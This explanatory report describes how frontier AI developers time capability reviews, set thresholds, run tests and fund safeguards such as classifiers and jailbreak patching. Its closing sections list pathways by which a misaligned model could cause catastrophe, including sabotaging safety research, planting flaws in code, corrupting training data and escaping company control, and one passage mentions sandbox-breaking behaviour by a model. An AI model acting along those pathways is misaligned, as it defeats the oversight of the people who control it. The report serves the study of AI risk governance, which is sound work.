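# Periodic capability assessment and resource allocation at frontier AI developers

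## What the cycle consists of

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They repeatedly test what harm their models could do if misused or acting on their own, and they decide how much computing power, staff and money to give to safety work. These two activities form a cycle. Test results show which protections a company will need, and if it hasn't built them in time, it must either hold the model back or accept the risk of using it.

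Developers test for dangerous capabilities, which the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) defines as any ability of an AI system to cause significant harm, through deliberate misuse or by accident. They concentrate on the most extreme harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, surveyed developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

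A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, and most safeguards are engineering projects that take months. The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes protections that the company's teams were still building for more advanced models. These included vetting for users who need looser limits, classifiers (smaller models that check requests and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones), slower and more thorough monitoring of what the classifiers let through, and a procedure for patching newly discovered jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Separate security work protected the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.

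Some safeguards are also research problems, which makes it hard to predict their lead time, meaning the time from deciding that a safeguard is needed to having it in working order. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example. On 19 February 2026 the company set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its public reward scheme, with only "moderate confidence" of success. It finished on 6 October, about seven and a half months later and ahead of its target of 1 January 2027. In its first policy, in 2024, Google DeepMind allowed for the possibility that a model might reach a dangerous level before the protections were ready, in which case the company would put further work on hold or add other precautions.

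Developers set out these arrangements in safety frameworks, published policies on how they assess severe risks and respond to them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI (2023) followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to the dates in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Legislators then drew on the frameworks in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a second document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European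 rules.

Developers publish a great deal about assessment but little about budgets. METR sorts the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine common elements, including capability thresholds, protection of weights, conditions for halting work and the timing of tests, but not budgets. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than sixty pages to a single kind of danger, misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers resources in half a line, as one of the duties of the officer who runs the policy. OpenAI likewise makes its chief executive, or a deputy, responsible for resourcing the framework. Neither passage gives a sum, a share or a formula. The press occasionally reports a figure. For example, CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had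 moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Any account of the full cycle is partly a reconstruction, because published policies describe the assessment stages closely but the step from a finding to a budget has to be inferred from job descriptions and scattered reports.

### One finding, from trigger to check

The cycle has six stages: a trigger, threat analysis, capability review, resource allocation, building safeguards, and a check that informs the next cycle. Suppose, for example, that a developer finishes training a model named Heron, which turns out to give real help with a biological weapons task.

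The cycle usually starts because of a rule the company wrote long before. Heron's developer reviews every new frontier model before release, so nobody has to decide whether to start a review. Unclear cases require judgement, such as a modest update that performs surprisingly well or a model meant only for use inside the company that built it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, decides whether the framework applies.

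Specialists, in this case biologists and security experts, write a threat model, which is a specific account of who could cause the harm, by what steps, and what part the AI would play. For Heron they describe a person with basic scientific training who wants to produce a known pathogen. The specialists think such people mostly fail because laboratory work goes wrong in ways that a novice cannot diagnose. A model able to diagnose the faults would remove that obstacle. The specialists turn this account into a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Similarly, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models.

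Developers can also leave a safety margin by setting the level that triggers action below the level they judge dangerous. The UK government listed such "buffer thresholds" in 2023 as a way to avoid overshooting. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a version called alert thresholds, which should warn the company if a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

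In the capability review that follows, the company compares test results and other evidence with its thresholds. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Heron's testers give the model the best tools available and use a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. Even so, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

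Automated tests come first, and Heron scores above the cutoff that the company set in advance. Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group could now find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a slower and deeper study. Heron's developer has a similar panel, which asks for a laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in procedure. Novices working with Heron correct seven in ten faults, compared with three in ten for novices using an ordinary search engine. No set rule determines whether that difference is large enough, so the panel has to use its judgment, and it finds that Heron has crossed the threshold.

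At Anthropic, by contrast, experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, learn of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

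After making the finding, Heron's safety team asks for resources: forty engineers for four months, computing power to run classifiers on every conversation, and money for outside testers. The engineers would have to leave product work, and the computing power would otherwise serve customers or train the next model. Heron has no allocation rule, which would fix or adjust the share of resources for safety work. The chief executive therefore weighs the request against every other request that month and gives the team twenty-five engineers.

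Developers train classifiers, add identity checks for customers in biology, and restrict access to the model weights. At this stage, OpenAI asks its teams to choose a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard, set the level it must reach, and record the results and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the chief executive or a deputy decides whether to release the model.

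The last stage is a check by people who did not build the safeguards. At Heron's developer, testers find that the classifiers miss requests spread over several conversations, and a board committee learns that the safety team had asked for forty engineers. In the next round, the specialists use the testers' finding to add a new path to the threat model, and the budget request starts from the work left undone. At OpenAI, such a committee can request information and, where necessary, have the board reverse a decision. Anthropic makes part of this feedback mandatory by requiring each Risk Report to cover changes in safeguards since the last one, decisions in the meantime to use new models internally, and any roadmap goals the company missed.

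The stages can overlap, as they did when OpenAI assessed its unreleased model Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in the model. Critical is the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds, and for cyberattacks it means, roughly, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The finding was preliminary, but OpenAI had already begun tightening security during Astra's development, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet the stricter standard, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. By 18 August, OpenAI was also revising its safety framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face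 breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical finding on 1 September. OpenAI had started building safeguards before the review ended, which its framework expressly allows once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. The safeguards take months to build and the review took under four weeks, so waiting for the result would have used up much of the time gained by the early warning.

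### Calendar, model or growth

Companies differ in what triggers a review. Anthropic now produces a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskiest internal ones. With a fixed schedule, planners have regular dates and the company reviews its models together, but models do not arrive on schedule. Anthropic therefore adds off-cycle reviews between the regular dates when an event such as a much stronger model calls for one. Deadlines can also hurt quality. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it lengthened the interval between rounds to avoid rushed work.

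Google DeepMind carries out its main assessment before the first external release of each new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version only if new abilities could undermine the earlier case for safety. OpenAI also reviews by model, and includes powerful agents that it uses only internally. Reviewing by model ensures that a company examines a new model closely before the public gets it, but it makes budgeting awkward. A review shortly before launch may reveal the need for a safeguard when little time is left to build it and customers are already waiting.

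A company can instead schedule reviews by measured growth. It picks a scale, often effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms so that models can be compared), and holds a review whenever its models have advanced by a set amount on it. In principle this suits a field of uneven speed best, because faster progress brings more frequent reviews, but in practice the measurement is weak. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale, yet the company admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Google DeepMind uses a looser version and may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if progress exceeds its safety margin.

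### Reviews that inform and reviews that bind

Heron's review informed the budget but did not determine it. The chief executive weighed the finding against other needs and granted less than the safety team wanted. A binding review would have removed that choice, for instance through a rule that automatically reassigned forty engineers if the threshold was crossed.

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contain no such rule. Some frameworks instead set conditions for proceeding. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model above its High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and its 2025 framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had determined what safeguards would be adequate. These conditions affect the budget indirectly. If a product cannot launch without an adequate classifier, the people who want to launch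 it have a reason to fund work on the classifier, but also a reason to argue that the existing one is good enough.

How binding a gate is depends on who can let a model through it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive can accept the remaining risk and can decide without the group, though the board may overrule the decision. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, provided OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer.

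Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 policy loosens this commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if others do not. Anthropic also sets public roadmap goals and grades its own progress against them. It argues that the world may be less safe if a careful company stops while others continue, and it hopes that public goals will still push it to prioritize difficult safety work. GovAI thought that, on balance, being honest about constraints was better than retaining promises a company would not follow in practice, but its verdict on the change depended on how Anthropic carries it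 out and how other companies react.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed an earlier gate. It argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still developing the framework that would make this standard practice.

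## What starts a review

Developers use five kinds of trigger: the end of a set period, growth in effective compute, a new release, a change in how the company uses a model internally, and an incident. The choice of trigger affects how much time a company has to build a safeguard after learning that it needs one.

### Five kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger for a review is elapsed time. The company holds another review some months after the last one, whether or not anything seems to have changed. This helps with faults that give no outward sign, because nobody has to notice a danger first. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had run exchanges with contractors without those filters for eleven months. Anthropic also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself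 in February. A schedule obliges a company to recheck its earlier conclusions, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will find such a gap. The February review evidently hadn't allowed for this one.

A trigger based on effective compute starts a review after a set amount of growth rather than a set amount of time. In an example from a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a developer that uses three times as much computation as before and makes its algorithms three times as efficient increases its effective compute ninefold. A developer growing ninefold every year would reach a fourfold increase, the trigger Anthropic once used, in about seven and a half months. If it made two years of that progress in one year, an 81-fold increase, it would reach the trigger in under four months.

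A release trigger ties the review to the moment when outsiders gain access to a model and can start to misuse it. Outsiders can also usually see when a model is released, so they can more easily notice a missing review.

Internal deployment needs its own trigger because a model can do damage without reaching a customer. Staff may give it access to sensitive systems or let it run research without supervision. The risk can rise when the model is given different work, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, so a rule tied only to releases would not have required a review.

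An incident, the last kind of trigger, can start a review only if someone detects it. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, draws on the company's own account of three cybersecurity incidents. The earliest occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, so OpenAI's disclosure in effect started the review.

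### How Anthropic changed its timetable

Anthropic's public log of changes shows how its timing rules have changed from one version to the next. The first version, from September 2023, called for evaluations every three months, a deadline the company missed by three days in 2024.

Anthropic disclosed the delay that October and said the extra days had produced better evaluations. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step. Without them, a model can look weaker than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but the omissions fit its explanation that the schedule was producing rushed work.

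Version 2, which took effect that month, doubled the interval from three months to six. Anthropic would now make a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements, meaning gains from fine-tuning and other work after the main training run. According to the log, the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The company also dropped some other fixed quantities, including the 1% of compute set aside for elicitation.

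Version 2 also contained a trigger based on test results. If a model reached a "checkpoint" for autonomous work, Anthropic would evaluate it further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. Under the first policy, the same abilities would have automatically required the stronger safeguards.

By early 2026 Anthropic needed more subjective judgement than it liked to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. This trigger only requires comparing a new model with a named older one, which is easier than judging whether the new model has crossed an abstract threshold. Anthropic published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

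Anthropic rewrote the whole policy later that month. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the compute measure disappeared from the timing rules and the calendar came back, in the form of the Risk Reports due every three to six months. The company would not tie these full reports to individual releases. Two kinds of event would require an off-cycle review in between:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than the models it has already covered.
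- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. It then has 30 days to publish an analysis.

At a minimum, Anthropic must include in its Risk Reports any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026, and two of the revisions affected timing. In May it refined the off-cycle rules. Under the February wording, Anthropic compared a new public model with those in the latest Risk Report. Under the later wording, it compares the model with every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, either in a Risk Report or in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. This avoids repeated analysis, but Anthropic aims to make Risk Reports more thorough than system cards, so a less thorough analysis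 can now raise the threshold at which the next model triggers a review.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, introduced a coverage date, a chosen day up to 30 days before publication. A Risk Report now only has to describe the company's models and activities as they stood on that day. Anthropic wanted to avoid adding very recent changes to a long document at short notice. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that Anthropic was considering another update, to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. The article relayed a TechCrunch report on the company's amended share-offering document.

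### How other developers time their reviews

The table below compares Anthropic's current triggers with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's row follows its 2025 framework, which the company was revising in August 2026.

| Developer | What starts the main review | What can start another | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last Risk Report | Public release of a much stronger model, or internal use of a much riskier one | Whether the difference is significant |
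| OpenAI | A new frontier model, or a powerful agent, even if only for internal use | A modest update that performs surprisingly well | Whether the framework applies, which the Safety Advisory Group decides |
| Google DeepMind | The first external release of a new frontier model | A later version with important new abilities, or progress that exceeds the safety margin | Whether new abilities could undermine the earlier case for safety |

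If Anthropic misjudges a new model, its regular schedule still requires a review within about six months. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where changes to the model trigger reviews, a series of small updates could add up to a large change without any one of them seeming to need a new assessment.

### What happens between the dates

Even with a regular schedule, a new model can go months without appearing in a report. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July, using the full 30 days its policy allows between the two. If the next report comes a full six months later, a model deployed on 16 July might not appear in a Risk Report until mid-February, seven months after its deployment. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* pointed out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the coverage date. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz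 wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but "now it seems like quite a while".

Anthropic has also been training models faster than it reports on them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarized an eleven-week METR investigation, which identified three recent unreleased models. Anthropic finished training them in July, in August to September, and in September to October. The August report covered the first, Model 2. Anthropic finished training the other two within three months of that report, so no scheduled review would have fallen between them, even at the shortest interval in its policy. Off-cycle reviews can close the gap, but only when Anthropic decides that a new model is different enough to need one.

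Researchers who advise governments also found a year between reports too long, so they added an update between editions, much as Anthropic adds off-cycle reviews. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, whose International AI Safety Report first appeared in January 2025, explained the change in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Since the start of that year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. The length of software tasks that leading systems could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August.

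### Growth that a compute trigger overlooks

Bengio and his co-authors also noted that these improvements had come mostly without larger training runs. If a company used only the computation in each run to decide when to hold a review, its models could have improved all year without triggering one.

METR's investigation of Anthropic is a more precise example. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main estimate that, since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A review trigger based on training compute would therefore have gone off about as often as before, even though the models were improving nearly twice as fast.

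Effective compute is supposed to solve this problem because it accounts for better algorithms. But the developer has to estimate how much extra computation would have produced the same improvement, and for post-training there may be no single answer. A round of reinforcement learning might greatly improve a model's programming and barely affect its knowledge of biology, so the estimate would depend on which ability the developer measured. In version 2, Anthropic avoided this difficulty by counting months of post-training work, which in practice added a calendar trigger to the compute trigger. That was a sensible precaution, but six months of post-training in 2026 may bring far more improvement than six months did in 2024.

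A developer could ignore computation and start a review when test scores rise by a set amount. Model 2 shows the weakness of relying on one score. It was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capabilities index, or roughly a month of progress, according to Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, an earlier model. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal work and had not given it a full range of general skills. If so, the general index would understate its progress in the work Anthropic used it for most.

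### What counts as "significantly more capable"

Anthropic described Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and said the gain was not as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Both statements fit the scores, but they don't settle whether the difference was significant. The general index suggests a routine step, while the research test suggests a large one. The policy sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify which measure to use, so careful readers could disagree about whether the same results called for an off-cycle review.

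In Anthropic's favour, no obvious numerical threshold would work better. If the company had promised a review for every five-point rise on its general index, Model 2 would not have triggered one. A lower threshold would trigger reviews of more models, including some whose improvements had nothing to do with severe harm.

The meaning of "publicly deploy" is also open to argument. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and acknowledged in its system card that the model was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, which the previous Risk Report had covered. An analysis on gentic.news argued that outsiders had gained access weeks earlier, citing Anthropic's statement that it first used the model internally and then gave it to a small group of external customers through a limited research programme. The early users included Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorganChase. If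 that counted as public deployment, Anthropic published its own analysis late. The ordinary meaning of "public" favours the company, but access by several of the world's largest firms carries some of the risks that a release review is meant to catch.

For internal models, the reporting deadline is also uncertain. Anthropic's 30 days begin when it determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, which could be well after staff start using it. A company that is slow to recognize a change therefore gets more time to report it. According to UA.News, Anthropic's share-offering document acknowledged this weakness, saying that the company had not always promptly identified a significant acceleration in model development and might fail to do so again.

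Anthropic's finding on automated research shows how long it can take to determine that a threshold has been met. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as explaining that it had relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

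In a system card dated the day before the announcement, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research. A review of individual models can therefore miss a change that appears only in the trend across them. If METR's reading of the July models is right, almost four months passed before the company made its finding.

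### Flexible rules and the case against them

Anthropic argues that precise rules would be worse. In 2024 it said that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also thought the science of evaluation was too immature to say exactly how large a safety margin a developer needs. By 2026 it had extended the argument to safeguards, having found detailed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It preferred to ask what a developer would have to show to make a convincing case for safety. The late evaluation of 2024 gives this position some support, because the teams would have complied with the policy by meeting the deadline exactly, but the test would have been worse.

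Critics reply that a company can bend a flexible rule just when it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, so readers have to rely on trust. He called the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Later, in his commentary on the August report, he predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. He also expected developers to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold it technically hadn't. He accepted that companies must sometimes relax a rule, but wanted a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending.

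The record so far partly supports both sides. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026, while its models were approaching the threshold. The July version specified that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it had found hard to define. The company still announced in November that it had met the threshold. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026) disputed its separate finding on Mythos 5.2, in a section of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* titled "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

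However, he changed his mind about the regular reports after reading the August edition. He wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of them, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming information it could have withheld. The reports also leave less to judgement than any other part of the timetable. Anthropic has to publish one within six months whatever it thinks of its latest model, whereas every faster review depends on a decision that something significant has changed.

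Anthropic could reduce that dependence by starting the 30-day clock on the day staff first put a model to regular use. It would then have to review more models that turn out not to matter. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it never intends to release, and a rule that covered them all could recreate the rushed testing of 2024. A narrower rule might apply only once a model takes on a substantial share of the company's coding or research. Anthropic would still have to choose the cutoff, but it could do so before knowing which model would reach it.

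## How threats are turned into capability findings

Once a review has started, the developer must turn a broad worry, such as an engineered pandemic, into a finding about one model. The steps include choosing threats, setting thresholds, testing the model and weighing the results. For example, in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026, the tests gave precise scores, but the finding still depended on judgement.

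### Choosing the threats

Anthropic sets thresholds for four threats. The first is that a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second is that it could help well-funded teams develop new ones. The third is misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, in a setting where it could commit serious sabotage. The fourth is the automation of research in fields where sudden progress could upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For the fourth threat, Anthropic currently tests only the automation of AI research, because models are probably strongest there, the ability is easier to measure, and faster AI progress could quickly bring on the other threats.

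If a threat isn't on the list, it has no threshold for a test result to cross. Anthropic's list omits cyberattacks, although OpenAI gives them their own category. Mowshowitz understood the argument that a cyberattack alone might not be catastrophic enough, but thought a company had to deal with the danger in practice. Anthropic does still test for it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, compared with 81.3% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic also blocks high-risk cybersecurity requests in Fable 5.2, the more widely offered version of the same model. It therefore devotes resources to a safeguard against cyberattacks even though its scaling policy doesn't define the level of ability that would require one.

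Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, Meta starts by naming catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. It holds periodic threat modelling exercises, with outside experts where necessary, to write scenarios in which someone uses a model to bring about one of these outcomes. Staff then list the capabilities each scenario would require and test for them. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, and would not release one that gave significant help but not enough to carry the scenario out. Repeating the exercise gives Meta a regular chance to add threats it had missed. However, the word "uniquely" narrows the rule on stopping development, since a model could make an attack far easier without being the only way to carry it out.

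### From a threat to a threshold

Anthropic's threat model for new biological weapons is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The team wants to create something with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic thinks the team's main obstacle today is a shortage of specialists who could guide the work, since there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. The dangerous capability is therefore the ability to stand in for one of them. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to do the whole job, from design and testing to release, without recruiting a specialist it would otherwise have needed.

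The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Keeping it fixed prevents a series of modest improvements from adding up, unnoticed, to as much help as a specialist would provide.

Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026 to track the threat more closely. Mowshowitz thought replacing scarce experts was a reasonable scenario to put first but worried about considering only that scenario. A model might instead make failed experiments so cheap that a team could succeed without expert guidance by trying repeatedly. Such a model would be dangerous but might not meet the threshold as written.

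### Testing Claude Mythos 5.2

Nobody can test this threshold directly by asking a team to build a weapon, so Anthropic uses other demanding scientific tasks. For Mythos 5.2 it ran an exercise with two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth metals, with 16 participants in each. Participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours and submitted reports, which graders scored. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from Anthropic's system card:

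- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 said so.
- No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The first two results measure speed, whereas the threshold concerns scarce expertise. If 16 hours is two working days, the participants worked about seven times as fast as they would have without the model. That speedup looks alarming, but a team that produces an unworkable plan in two days rather than fifteen has not replaced a specialist. The feasibility score is more relevant to the threshold, and it was low. The highest-rated report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which suggests that the model added to expertise its users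 already had, although one report is weak evidence.

Anthropic's written observations are consistent with this. The model was very good at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging how new an idea was and which technical details mattered. It also cited papers that were only superficially relevant. A team would want a world-class specialist to make these judgements.

A low score can also mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model could do. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed at least partly to the software around the model rather than the model itself. An attacker with months to spare could fix such problems. Similarly, in an automated test of RNA design, Anthropic gave the previous model, Mythos 5.1, two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the units of text that models read and write),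 which cost about $50 at the company's prices. The attackers in Anthropic's threat model have millions of dollars, so a score achieved with those resources may be a poor guide to what they could do.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but objected that readers could not tell which higher number would have changed the finding. He said the general method was to gather a lot of data and then rely on "vibes", though he thought the decisions were usually good. He worried more that someone would eventually find a way around the model's weaknesses, and that tests of this kind might not reveal the change in advance.

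A company can also record how sure it is of a finding. In its September system card, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below the same threshold, and it kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version of Fable. Such qualified findings fit the policy it adopted in February. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic now puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing the overall risk.

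### What goes into a Risk Report

While a system card describes one model, Anthropic's Risk Report must combine the evidence on all the models within its scope and explain what follows from it. The company must give its criteria for choosing threats, describe each one, and present its tests of each model's abilities and behaviour. It must also list the safeguards in place and discuss how well they work. It then has to estimate the risk that remains from each threat after those safeguards, and the overall level of risk. Finally, it must explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk and how it plans to keep monitoring and reducing it.

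These estimates concern absolute risk, so Anthropic cannot call a model safe merely because a rival's model is just as dangerous. It may still cite the rival's model as part of its case for continuing. If it does so when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must also include a comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

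The policy doesn't require a Risk Report to include a safeguard's cost, staffing or lead time, so a chief executive can read a complete report without getting an estimate of how much it will cost to act on a finding.

Colleagues who challenge a draft look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this criticism along with the draft, so they can see objections the drafters did not accept. After approving the report, they send the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can request an outside review, though Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report.

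Anthropic tried a version of this process in 2025. For a pilot report on risks as of that summer, it gave its internal Stress-Testing Team and METR all the text it had removed from the public version, and asked both whether the removals were appropriate. It edited the report further after their reviews (Anthropic, 2025).

Wider circulation inside the company provides another check. At least 200 employees must receive the final report unredacted. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to that version, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the evidence was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Other staff with regular clearance now get a lightly redacted version. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That choice is valuable because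 the officer's roles could conflict. The officer approves the risk assessment and the release of models, interprets the policy, and oversees whether safety work has enough resources.

In the August report, Anthropic also published Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude warned that training might have affected the assessments Anthropic was using as evidence of alignment. The criticism was substantive, but a Claude model is hardly an independent reviewer of a report about the risks of Claude models.

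### What Anthropic concluded in August 2026

In its 186-page August report, Anthropic still rated the risk of the most serious harms as low, but it raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios described the report as less reassuring than the previous edition.

Anthropic made a long argument for that rating. It listed eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws in code, corrupted training data for later models, and escape to computers outside the company's control. It divided the risk from these pathways into three parts: misalignment it already knew about, unknown misalignment that occurs across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that occurs only in particular ones. For each part,

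risk = probability of occurrence × harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented.

Anthropic had already observed some misalignment, so the probability of known misalignment was high, but it judged the expected harm from it low. It thought widespread unknown misalignment very unlikely, partly because signs should have appeared in training or testing. If it was wrong about that, it thought its chances of limiting the harm were only somewhat good. It was less confident about misalignment confined to particular situations, which tests can more easily miss, but still judged the expected harm low. Mowshowitz accepted the equation as true by definition but doubted that anyone could measure its terms.

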